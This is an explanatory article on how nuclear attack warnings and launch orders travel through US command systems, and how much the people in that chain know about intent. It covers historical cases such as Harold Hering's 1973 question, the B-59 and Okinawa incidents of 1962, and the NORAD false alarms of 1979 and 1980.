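# Information flow and AI decision support in nuclear command and early warning

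## How warnings and launch orders travel, and who is told what

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn a government of nuclear attack and carry its leader's decisions to the nuclear forces. In the United States, it includes infrared satellites, radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon, and the crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite estimates of more than 200 separate systems, most of them designed during the Cold War and many also carrying conventional military traffic.

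General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of the country's nuclear forces, described the system's job as knowing when to shoot, knowing that the order is authentic and knowing when to stop, but he did not include knowing why. The people on duty deal mostly in physical facts and codes: where a missile was launched, which way it is heading, whether a message matches the sealed card in the safe. They hear much less about strategic intent, the purpose behind military activity. An attack, a test and a satellite launch can produce the same plume of heat, and a genuine launch order looks the same whether the president had good or bad grounds for it. The armed forces' plans to add artificial intelligence to the warning system have reopened the old question of how much the people in the chain should know about intent.

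The American system must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use, and that nobody can ever use them otherwise. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the official names for these requirements as positive control and negative control. Back-up command aircraft and several independent radio links support positive control, while electronic locks on the weapons and the rule that two people must act together support negative control.

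Negative control forbids only the use of nuclear weapons without the president's authorisation. An order that a president gives because of a false alarm is still authorised, so the locks and codes will not block it. Protection against that mistake has to come earlier, from the warning chain and from the conversation in which the president decides.

### From a heat plume to a launch order

Strategic warning is intelligence that an adversary is preparing or intends to attack. Tactical warning is sensor evidence that an attack has been launched. These terms are used loosely, and Saltini and colleagues, for instance, put radars and satellites under strategic warning. A 2011 STRATCOM instruction on missile warning defines strategic warning as a notice that hostilities may be imminent, arriving minutes, days or longer beforehand and probably from intelligence sources. The command released a redacted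 copy in 2018, which Hayes (2026) reviews point by point for the Nautilus Institute in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. The instruction may since have been replaced, but it remains an unusually detailed public description of how the people on watch work.

The usual source for the timing is Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s who became a leading critic of the American alert posture. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) sets out a hypothetical Russian missile strike minute by minute. It is one expert's reconstruction, and a real crisis would not keep to it, but its total time agrees with other estimates. Andrew Brown, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives a flight time of under thirty minutes for intercontinental missiles in either direction.

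About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust. The data go immediately to watch teams at STRATCOM, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America. STRATCOM's instruction divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a real event from a background of aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means using details such as direction and location to work out whether the event threatens American interests. Notification means telling the command centres the result, covering "who, what, when, and where". STRATCOM acknowledges in the same document that its staff can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never reduce it to zero.

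The NORAD and STRATCOM teams have about three minutes, until minute four, to declare whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear attack on North America is under way. According to *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director contacts the sensor sites in that time while the Pentagon opens a conference call with the other command posts. The director tells everyone on the call whether the launch is a threat.

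That call, the missile display conference, is the bottom rung of a ladder, and in the Cold War it was routine. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, an inquiry that followed the NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980, counted between 1,500 and 2,000 such calls a year, of which fewer than 100 concerned a possible threat to North America. The next rung is the threat assessment conference. It brings in senior officers, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and sets off protective steps such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off. The top rung, the missile attack conference, brings in the president. By 1980 no alarm had gone that far. (The 2011 instruction has a "National Event" and a "National Threat" conference, which look like later names for the lower rungs.)

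Two episodes show what it took to raise an alert one level, to a threat assessment conference. On 3 October 1979, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile, and the command centres convened a conference. A Cold War White House note, also posted by the archive, describes a conference triggered by two real missiles, which the Soviet Union fired from the Kurile Islands on 14 March. Launches from there were not unusual, but the area that one of the missiles might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Bomber command changed its readiness at 21:30, and the president's airborne command post began to roll at 21:32, as the conference opened. Five minutes later, the watch teams had worked out from further tracking data that both missiles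 would land in Kamchatka, and they closed the call without needing to know the Soviet Union's intentions.

If confidence is medium or high, the staff notify the president between minutes four and nine and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. At about minute nine STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences, and recommends what to do. In Blair's account, the briefing on consequences mainly covers civilian deaths in Russia. The options come from a library of prepared plans, which planners can adapt to the crisis.

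Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, between minutes ten and fifteen. Watch teams can then check the satellite alarm against a sensor that works on a different physical principle, which specialists call dual phenomenology. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so sunlight on a cloud might cause a false satellite alarm but should not also produce a radar track. On Blair's timetable, though, the president's briefing starts before the radar evidence arrives, and Hays thinks satellite indications alone might be enough to wake a president. The safeguard people usually cite against false alarms therefore becomes available only partway through the briefing. Blair also expects stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast to escape detection altogether.

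The president has until about minute seventeen to decide. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and some ten other senior figures should be on the line, but Blair says that they sometimes fail to connect in time, and that they listen in silence unless the president asks for their views. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, points out that the decision needs no second vote. No one can countermand the order once the missiles have launched. The defence secretary need not take part either. By law, the chain of command runs through the defence secretary unless the president directs otherwise, and Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, presumes that this exception explains why the launch procedure skips the secretary.

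The president then tells the Pentagon's war room which option he has chosen, and its staff check his identity with a code. Between minutes eighteen and twenty they format and send the launch order, a message about half the length of a tweet. It contains the launch time, the option, the codes that unlock the weapons and the codes that prove the message is genuine. Missile crews authenticate it, enter the targets and turn their keys by about minute twenty-two, and the missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. Russian warheads begin to land between minutes twenty-seven and thirty.

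### Launch on warning

The timetable is tight because the United States wants to be able to launch on warning, which means firing on sensor evidence of an attack before any warhead lands. The deadline comes from the land-based missiles, which sit in silos at known locations and which an attacker would want to destroy first. Submarines do not need to fire as quickly. In Blair's scenario, they begin at minute thirty-five or later, after the first Russian warheads have hit, and bombers release their weapons hours after that.

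The terms "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" are used inconsistently. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff once defined them identically, while Strategic Air Command, STRATCOM's predecessor, reserved "launch under attack" for a launch delayed until officers had confirmation of an attack. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first detonations. These definitions differ in how much evidence a president would have before ordering a launch.

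Officials have argued over launch on warning since the late 1950s. Its defenders thought mainly about deterrence. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, believed in 1970 that the possibility of such a launch would make a Soviet strike on American silos risky and unattractive, and in office he supported adding a launch-under-attack option to the war plan. William Odom, an officer on Carter's White House staff, wanted the option removed. He argued in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack, and that the American missiles would in any case fly towards silos the Soviets had already emptied. Paul Nitze, a veteran of several administrations, thought the practice inexcusably dangerous during an intense crisis. Under President Reagan's directive NSDD-13, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning,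 but would leave Soviet planners very unsure of what it might do.

Brown's case requires only that an adversary believe the president might use the option. Odom's and Nitze's objections concern what happens if a president does use it, when the decision would depend on the quality of the warning. The two sides were to some extent answering different questions, which may be why neither persuaded the other. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that in other scenarios leaders might have days or weeks, which would give them time to ask what the other side wants.

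### Three kinds of information about intent

"Intent" covers three things that people in the chain might or might not know: what the adversary plans, what their own side is doing (such as exercises, test launches and changes of alert), and why their leader has given an order. The table shows roughly who receives what in the American system. It is based on STRATCOM's 2011 instruction and on Blair's and Hays's accounts. None of these is a list of access rights, so some cells are inferences from the procedures.

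| Role | The adversary's plans | Own side's activity | Reasons for an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and radar operators | Not part of what they report | Planned domestic launches, labels on exercises | No order exists yet |
| NORAD warning centre and commander | Intelligence combined with sensor data | The same, for the whole of North America | No order exists yet |
| STRATCOM commander | NORAD's assessment and intelligence | Readiness of the nuclear forces | Hears them if the president voices them on the call |
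| President | Intelligence chiefs, if there is time to ask | Whatever the briefers mention | Supplies them |
| Pentagon war room | Whatever comes up on the call | Whatever comes up on the call | Hears them on the call, passes on only the order |
| Launch crews | Nothing in the order | Alert level, labels on exercises | None |

NORAD combines evidence about an adversary's plans with evidence from sensors. DeGering (2016), in *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*, describes how its missile and space staff pass "all source" information to the commander, who must give a formal assessment to the US president and the Canadian prime minister. DeGering also notes that when an unidentified aircraft approaches, NORAD acts to find out its actual intentions, for example by sending fighters up to look. Nobody can do that with a ballistic missile, so any judgement about its purpose has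 to come from what people knew before launch.

Information about friendly launches and exercises travels mostly as labels. The 2011 instruction puts pre-planned American and Canadian launches in one category with scheduled foreign launches from their test ranges, and sorts them by whether the sensors will probably detect them. Voice reports made for practice must begin with the word "exercise" spoken three times. Blair writes that he personally knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He gives no date or further detail, so the account rests on his word, but a system that relies on labels is prone to this kind of error.

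The war room sends out a launch order without the reasons for it. Its staff have listened to the conference from the beginning, so they may know what the satellites showed, what the radars added and how sure the commanders were, but the message they send is too short to include any of this. A missile crew will know the alert level, which the Joint Chiefs send to all the services as a crisis deepens, and can draw its own conclusions. An order would be far stranger in a quiet week than after days of rising alert, but the crew's procedure has no step for taking that into account.

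### Why the information stops where it does

The table reflects a practice that military organisations call compartmentalisation, or "need to know", which restricts information to the people who need it for their own task. Four reasons for it apply here, some stronger than others.

Secrecy is the best-documented reason for limiting who is told what. The President and the Bomb's *Nuclear launch process* traces the silence around launch procedure to a long-standing fear that an adversary who knew too much about it could disrupt it. The same thinking applies to the weapons, so no single person has enough information to complete the critical steps of arming or firing one. Secrecy is a good reason to keep the war plan from a crew, but a much weaker reason to keep a watch officer from learning that a friendly country is about to launch a research rocket.

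The obvious reason the launch order contains so little is speed. The message has to reach submerged submarines over radio bands that carry very little data, and every added sentence would take time to write, send and check. The amount of error people will accept for the sake of speed varies even within the warning system. For short-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, commanders have adopted what STRATCOM calls "assured" warning, which prioritizes the fastest possible report and accepts more false ones. For an attack on the homeland, the instruction requires "unambiguous" warning. Hayes thinks this requirement is often misleading, "if not delusional", because information in a crisis is usually degraded. Both kinds of warning rely on the same satellites and ground stations.

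Launch crews are not told the reasons for an order because they are expected to obey it. Positive control requires that they fire when a valid order comes, and drill is meant to make that automatic. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. If the order came with reasons, some crews would weigh them, and the president could no longer count on every missile he ordered being launched. An enemy might also try to plant doubts among the crews. The drawback is that crews who cannot judge an order cannot catch a mistaken one, and by that stage no one else is left to catch it.

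The last reason is to keep sensor reports free of political expectation. No official source quoted here states this outright, but it follows from the way the checks work. Under the 2011 instruction, an operator's notification depends on the physical characteristics of the event. An operator who has read alarming intelligence might report a doubtful signal that he would have dismissed in a calmer month. The commander, who has read the same intelligence, would then take the report as fresh evidence and become more alarmed, even though the report partly reflects what he had already read. Shared expectations also weaken two-sensor confirmation, because the two operators' reports are no longer independent.

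This is a good argument for not telling some people what the adversary is thought to be planning while they read a screen. It is no reason to withhold that information from whoever interprets the reports, and it has little bearing on information about one's own exercises. Practice doesn't follow it strictly either. At the sites that warn of short-range missiles, an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions to release a report, which guards against accidental alarms. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce that to one. The general mood can therefore still affect the operator's work through the rules, loosening a check when people are most ready to believe an alarm.

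### Other nuclear states

Less information is available about systems outside the United States. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's system as comparable to the American one, in that it is large, inherited from the Cold War and controlled by a single decision-maker. China has a simpler system with less old hardware to replace. India and Pakistan each put a collective body headed by the prime minister in charge. Both keep their command centres close to the seat of government, raising concern that one strike could disable them. Britain's prime minister writes "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if they lose all contact with home. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

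The National Security Archive calls Soviet nuclear strategy "largely undocumented". The available evidence suggests that Soviet planners at first thought their warning systems too weak for a quick launch, then accepted the idea as the systems improved. Blair argued that launch on warning then became central to the Soviet and later the Russian posture, and remarks by President Putin in October 2018 suggest the same. This evidence does not show what a Russian watch officer learns about American exercises, or what a Chinese crew hears when an order comes. Even in the United States, much is classified, including the rules for certifying NC3 equipment and official information about alert levels. The Pentagon classified one of Blair's studies of command and control, written for a congressional research office, so highly that the National Security Archive has not been able to find a copy.

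## Crews given orders without reasons: 1962 and the Hering case of 1973

In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and eventually from the service. This is one of the few documented cases of someone inside the launch chain challenging the use of orders without reasons, though the documents come mostly from his side.

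Hering had spent most of his career in the Air Rescue Service, flying helicopters under fire in South-East Asia to pick up downed airmen. Facing a desk job, he chose missiles to stay near the front line. His fullest account is in Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), a radio documentary in which, at 81, he reads from the letter he wrote at the time.

At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, Hering's class learned how two officers decode a launch order separately, compare results and turn their keys at the same moment. Both wore pistols, in case one of them tried to force a launch. Hering thought these checks were good. Then the class discussed pre-emptive strikes, in which the United States would fire first, and he noticed nobody had mentioned any check on the person who gives the order. At the end of the lesson, he asked the instructor about this, and the instructor told him to put the question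 in writing.

Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* gives the question in its famous form, which is about whether the president is sane. Hering's letter is broader, covering unlawful orders and arguably mistaken ones too. He wrote that he might one day have to launch because of "an invalid, unlawful order", and asked how he could be sure that he was taking part in a justifiable act. He objected to placing blind faith in one man's judgement, which health, personality and politics might all affect. He also wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience". Even a sane president can give an unlawful order or be wrong about whether missiles are on their way.

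About six days before Hering was due to graduate, the Air Force took him off the course. Superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he had no need to know. By his account, a military judge offered to tear up the question so everyone could forget it, but he still wanted an answer. The historian Alex Wellerstein tracked Hering down for the documentary and obtained his journal. Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, shows the passage in which officers tell Hering, in front of his family, that they have disqualified him.

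Hering took the matter to a board of inquiry. He argued that his officer's oath bound him to carry out only lawful orders, so he needed a way to tell whether a launch order was lawful. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum reports in Slate that the Air Force said this information was beyond his "need to know". Hering gave his best-known reply in an interview, not before the board, saying he felt he did have a need to know "because I am a human being".

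The board recommended his discharge. He spent about two years on appeals, wrote to members of Congress and the president, and asked for another posting if the Air Force would not give him the information. Instead, the Air Force withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel, ended his flight pay, withdrew his top secret clearance and permanently disqualified him from the programme that screens people for nuclear duty. When his appeals ran out, it ordered him to retire. He became a long-distance lorry driver and later a counsellor for the Salvation Army. Decades later he told Rosenbaum that he had thought his actions proper "but felt shame".

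General Russell Dougherty, who headed Strategic Air Command, gave a different account in a statement that Radiolab's reporter read to Hering. Dougherty said he had examined the record and found that Hering repeatedly promised to turn his key, but each time added a condition, such as if he thought the order legal, if he thought the circumstances required it, or if he was convinced of its moral necessity. Hering denied saying any of this. He said he had never wanted to second-guess the president, only to hear that some check existed. When the programme was made, Wellerstein was still trying to get the Air Force's own records, so the programme could not test either man's version against a transcript. Hering's letter supports him on the main point, because in it he promises to fire, though a commander could still have taken "a conflict of conscience" as a condition.

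Hering asked only to know, in advance and in general terms, how the system guards against a bad decision at the top. He did not want an explanation with each launch order, and an instructor could have answered him in a classroom without delaying any launch. The difficulty may have been that an honest answer would have confirmed what he feared, though the Air Force never gave this as its reason. William Perry, defence secretary under President Clinton, told Radiolab that nobody has the right to countermand a president's decision, and that the president could go ahead even if everyone in the room thought it a bad idea.

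### What a valid code proves

The Pentagon's war room checks the president's identity before a launch order goes out. The crew then makes its own check, which Knight-Boyle (2025) describes in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The officers open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, the crew knows that the message came from someone with access to the right codes and that nobody altered it on the way.

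A matching code does not show that the warning behind the order was correct, that the president was well, that the strike would be lawful, or even that the sender meant to send a real order and not a practice one. Rosenbaum asks, "Who authenticates the authenticator?" He also reports a claim by Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, that in the 1970s Blair worked out how to launch a large number of missiles without any authorisation. The story rests on Blair's word, and Rosenbaum's article gives the number of missiles as 200 in one place and 150 in another. If it is true, a valid code proved somewhat less than the Air Force believed.

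American military law requires crews to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones, and refusing a lawful order in wartime can bring the death penalty. Knight-Boyle points out that launch officers underground have "effectively no context" for an order and don't know whether it responds to an attack, so they have no basis for deciding whether it is lawful. The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that the system presumes an order is legal if it comes through the chain of command from a competent authority. Crews therefore rely on their superiors to have checked that the order is lawful.

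Crews could not tell from the order itself whether it was lawful, because the lawfulness of a nuclear strike depends heavily on what is happening at the time. Greg Weaver, a former senior Pentagon official who worked on nuclear policy, gave Knight-Boyle an example. A strike that kills 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it saves 170 million Americans, provided the planners can show that it would. The same strike on a day when there was nothing to prevent would be a crime. In both cases the crew would receive the same kind of message, with an option number, a time and some codes.

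### Should crews know the reasons?

The main argument against giving crews reasons is deterrence. Sonya McMullen, a missile officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that the threat to retaliate fails if the other side doubts that crews will carry it out. Wellerstein, who wants stronger checks on the president, agreed that a crew member in Hering's position poses a real problem for that threat. The threat is less credible if people at the bottom of the chain decide for themselves. Air Force doctrine from 2015, which Wellerstein quotes, adds a constitutional argument that using nuclear weapons "will always be a political decision and not a military one", which implies that a lieutenant in a bunker should not reconsider it.

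Crews who judged the reasons for an order could also be deceived about them. A crew underground can check a code against a card in its safe, but it cannot check a statement that Russian missiles are in flight, so a plausible reason is much easier to fake than a code. Someone inside the system who wanted an unauthorised launch could attach a convincing reason to the order. An enemy who knew that crews looked for a justification could try to persuade them that it was false, perhaps by spreading reports that the alarm was an error.

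Hering, however, told Radiolab that the system should not put people in a position where they are just following orders. Knight-Boyle also makes a practical objection, arguing that locks and codes do not stop an order the president has authorised, so only people can prevent one that is illegal or based on a misunderstanding, and uninformed crews cannot help with that.

Even a crew that knew the reasons for its orders could not stop a launch alone. An Air Force missile squadron has fifty missiles and five crews of two officers. When both officers in a crew turn their keys, the crew casts one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. At least four of the five crews would therefore have to fail to vote to stop a launch.

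If each crew independently had a one-in-ten chance of refusing, the chance that four or five of them refused would be 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046, or roughly one in 2,200. Even if each crew had a one-in-two chance of refusing, the missiles would launch about four times in five.

Scattered doubts would therefore neither stop a mistaken order nor do much damage to deterrence. This weakens the Air Force's case against Hering, since one troubled major could hardly have disabled a squadron, but it also weakens the idea of the conscientious crew as a safeguard. If every crew received the same explanation with the order, however, they would probably doubt it for the same reason, and an unconvincing explanation could stop a whole squadron at once. That would be very welcome if the alarm were false, but disastrous for deterrence if an enemy had found a way to cause the refusal.

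A single informed officer has far more influence on an American missile submarine than in a missile field. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people, including the captain, and no neighbouring crews can outvote a refusal.

One compromise would be for authentication to prove more, without telling crews the reasons for an order. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, both national security scholars, have proposed that the defence secretary certify a president's order as valid and the attorney general certify it as legal. Crews would then know that two more people had looked at the grounds for the order. Knight-Boyle objects that this would slow the process and give unelected officials an effective veto. A more basic weakness is that the requirement would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack", which everyone involved would believe existed during a convincing false alarm.

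When Radiolab's hosts put both sides to McMullen, she called it a dilemma and did not resolve it. She said she liked checks and balances, but any new check would also signal to an adversary that there was now some doubt.

### What commanders say about illegal orders

Since crews cannot judge an order, the officers who speak to the president must do so. Several have described in public what they would do. General Robert Kehler, who led STRATCOM from 2011 to 2013, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning and asked for a nuclear strike, he would first ask his own operations centre what was happening. He would then consider whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. He said that whoever takes such a call should answer that "we need more information". He found it implausible that officers would simply carry out an illegal order,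 though he conceded it was possible in theory.

General John Hyten, then STRATCOM's commander, told the Halifax International Security Forum in 2017 that if the president ordered something illegal, he would tell him so. The president would then ask what would be legal, and the two would work out other options. Hyten said he had trained in the law of armed conflict every year for 36 years, and he sounded irritated that people thought commanders had not considered the question. The commentary published with the transcript notes that he left much open, including how often and how formally STRATCOM discusses the scenario.

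Vice Admiral Richard Correll, nominated in 2025 to lead STRATCOM, answered written questions from the Senate Armed Services Committee before his hearing. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he answers "Yes" to whether the president should be the sole authority for nuclear use and promises to provide military advice "to effectuate lawful orders as directed". Hering also said that he would carry out lawful orders, but a STRATCOM commander would probably be on the call with the president and could ask what the order was for.

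These assurances are strongest in the case that worries the public most, a president who wakes up one morning and orders a strike for no reason, because officers would have time to keep asking questions. Perry told Radiolab that during an apparent attack the president would have about six or seven minutes to decide. Kehler's questions would then be easy to answer, because a screen full of incoming missiles is an extreme circumstance by any standard. A lawful order based on a false alarm would pass both his test and Hyten's. Weaver has little fear of a president launching out of the blue, but he thinks there is not much protection against one who behaves erratically during a war.

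Senior officials have sometimes tried to add their own check on presidential launch orders. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, worried by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers in the nuclear chain to call him if an order came in the last days of President Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates had no duty to comply with either request. Both men wanted someone who knew the president's state of mind to hear the order before it went out, but neither tried to inform the crews.

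Wellerstein doubts that officers would refuse a correctly formatted and authenticated order. He expects them to find a way around a plainly deranged command, but worries more about a merely rash one. In his view, relying on officers to refuse means hoping that the system will fail in a convenient way.

### B-59, October 1962

A launch crew in Hering's position would have had a valid order but no reasons for it. The officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 had neither on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that Moscow had sent towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo among its conventional ones. American destroyers found it in the Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant to signal it to surface. The pursuit kept the submarine deep, where it could not receive radio messages from Moscow. Its batteries were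 running out, and the air inside was hot and foul.

A few days earlier, the Pentagon had written a procedure under which ships would drop a handful of harmless charges to signal a submarine to surface, and the State Department had sent the text to Moscow. Officers from the Soviet submarines later said that it never reached them. It is unclear where the message stopped, but by their account the crew of B-59 heard explosions close to the hull without knowing that they were a signal to surface.

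What happened next is much less certain. The main witness is Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team on board and published his recollections some forty years later. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started above them and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Savitsky then controlled his anger and, after consulting the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, decided to surface. The Intercept's *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015) names Arkhipov as one of the officers who prevented the accidental use of Russian nuclear weapons, and popular versions say he cast the only vote against firing. Orlov does not go that far. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky gave the order at all. In the 1990s, Arkhipov said the greatest danger came after the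 submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing and dazzling the men on the bridge with searchlights. A captain could easily have taken that for an attack.

There is better evidence for the missing notice than for Arkhipov's veto, and the notice matters more here. The crew did not know what the Americans meant by the charges, though the Americans had been willing to tell them. None of the arguments for keeping reasons from crews applies to that information. A captain who knew that the charges were signals would still have had to decide whether to believe the Americans, but he would have had an explanation for the noise other than war.

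### Okinawa, October 1962

The next day, according to John Bordne, an American crew came close to launching its missiles by mistake. Bordne was an airman with a missile unit on Okinawa, the Japanese island that the United States then governed. He told his story at a United Nations event in 2015, which The Intercept reported on. Captain William Bassett, the senior field officer on his shift, was responsible for facilities that could launch 32 nuclear cruise missiles.

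On each shift, the missile operations centre radioed the time, the weather and a code, which normally did not match the one the crew held. On 28 October the first part matched, which meant instructions would follow. The second part matched too, so the launch officers were to open their pouches and take out the third part. That also matched, which meant the crew was supposed to fire.

Bassett held back because the regulations allowed crews to launch only at DEFCON 1, the highest state of readiness, and American forces were at DEFCON 2. While he tried to find out whether the order was real, a lieutenant decided that Bassett had no authority to stop the launch and told his own men to fire their four missiles. Bassett threatened to have the lieutenant shot. He then telephoned the major who had sent the code. The major realised his mistake and told the crews to stand down. Bordne says that he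 and others later took part in the major's court martial.

Bassett died in 2011, and in 2015 Bordne was the only participant willing to speak on the record. A second veteran had confirmed the story anonymously to a Japanese news outlet, and Blair, who took part in the UN discussion, found Bordne credible. By 2015 the National Security Archive had requested the unit's official history and any court-martial records, which could settle the matter. Other men who served in the Okinawa missile units have since publicly rejected the story. Bordne may also misremember the alert level. Histories of the crisis generally put Strategic Air Command at DEFCON 2 and other American forces at DEFCON 3, so a tactical missile unit in the Pacific would have been a step lower than he remembers. The order would still have come at the wrong alert level, so the story would remain coherent, but the discrepancy is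 a reason for caution about the details. Without documents, the incident remains unproven and disputed.

If it did happen, authentication failed in the way Hering's question implies, because every code matched although nobody had decided to launch. Bassett caught the error without knowing anyone's reasons. He had information from outside the order, a rule saying what that information should have been, and a telephone. Giving crews these things would require much less than explaining every order to every crew. In a real attack, however, a captain who stopped to phone would have caused the delay that defenders of unquestioning obedience fear, and the lieutenant, by Bordne's account, was doing what launch crews are trained to do.

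Crews may not learn the reasons afterwards. In an interview broadcast by WFSU (2026), Colonel Randall Lanning, a retired launch officer, recalled a night some fifty years earlier when he came close to launching. He never found out exactly what had happened. The broadcast suggests that the Soviet Union may have been testing how quickly the Americans would respond. Lanning said that at 74 he was not sure what he would do in that silo now.

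### Perimeter

In the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, a set of conditions took the place of an explanation. The system entered service in the mid-1980s and was meant to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems. In his description, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. A small duty crew in a deep bunker would then watch for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, picked up by seismic, light and radiation sensors, and for a loss of contact with the General Staff. If both occurred, the crew would send up rockets that, in flight, would broadcast launch orders to the missile forces. Unlike an authentication code, these conditions are evidence of what has happened, and together they make an attack on the Soviet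 Union very likely. The crew would not know who had attacked, how large the attack was or whether anyone was trying to end the war, and accounts differ on whether it was free to do nothing. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

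## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Unlike launch crews, who had only a code to rely on, the officers who judged missile warnings could compare several sources of information. Between November 1979 and June 1980, faults at NORAD repeatedly caused false alarms. Each time, the officers worked out that no attack was under way, mostly by noticing which sources disagreed.

The command posts dealt with doubtful signals every day. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences, the lowest level of emergency call, in 1979 and another 2,159 in the first half of 1980, when there were about twelve a day. Each followed a real sensor detection or a change in sensor settings. The command posts held another 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in early 1980 because a detection might have threatened North America. These made up just under 4 per cent of the 3,850 calls.

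Only four alarms in those eighteen months reached the next level, the threat assessment conference. The radar error at Mount Hebo and the Soviet launch from the Kurile Islands caused two of them. The other two, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, began in NORAD's equipment. NORAD told the senators that its machines might send out false information two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these incidents before June 1980.

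### 9 November 1979

Shortly before nine in the morning, screens at NORAD in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at the Pentagon's alternate command centre in Maryland showed a massive Soviet missile strike. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Geoffrey Forden describes an attack on American command posts and nuclear forces, the kind officers had trained to expect. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. The attack was a simulation for testing NORAD's computers that had somehow entered the live display.

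The fullest official account is a memo from Harold Brown, the defence secretary. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) urged colleagues to put it before President Carter. Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. They began the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president or the defence secretary on board.

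Meanwhile, officers compared the display with the sensors. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had found none. Brown wrote that officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed the contradictions in less than a minute. By his account, the conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. The shorter time may mark when officers were convinced, and the longer when NORAD formally said so.

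Accounts also differ on whether nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert. Forden writes that Minuteman missile control centres received a preliminary warning, and Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown wrote within days of the event, but he was also defending the system to Carter. Forden and Wright both repeat an explanation of the cause that the declassified papers contradict, so their other details may also be unreliable.

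One explanation for the 1979 false alarm is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation was already running as a test of the computers when it crossed into the regular display. NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Four months after the alarm, its commander, General James Hartinger, was still unsure whether to blame a person, the computer or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money.

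The people watching the screens apparently did not know that a test was running, although someone else on the American side did. Brown's remedy suggests this, since he barred staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without first coordinating and warning everyone concerned.

Advance notice of a test helped people recognise a similar error in March 1980. *NORAD False Events* (1980), by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes two consecutive days when test data entered the system as real. On 5 March, the computer at a new radar site, not yet in service, mistook a simulated target for a real one. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly. Before the second test, NORAD had notified all participants 72 hours ahead, turned on test lights in its command centre and opened a voice line to every user. Everyone recognised the error immediately,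 and no forces reacted. NORAD still convened a display conference on both days, so even the people who knew about the test went through the checks. A general was watching each time, which may have helped.

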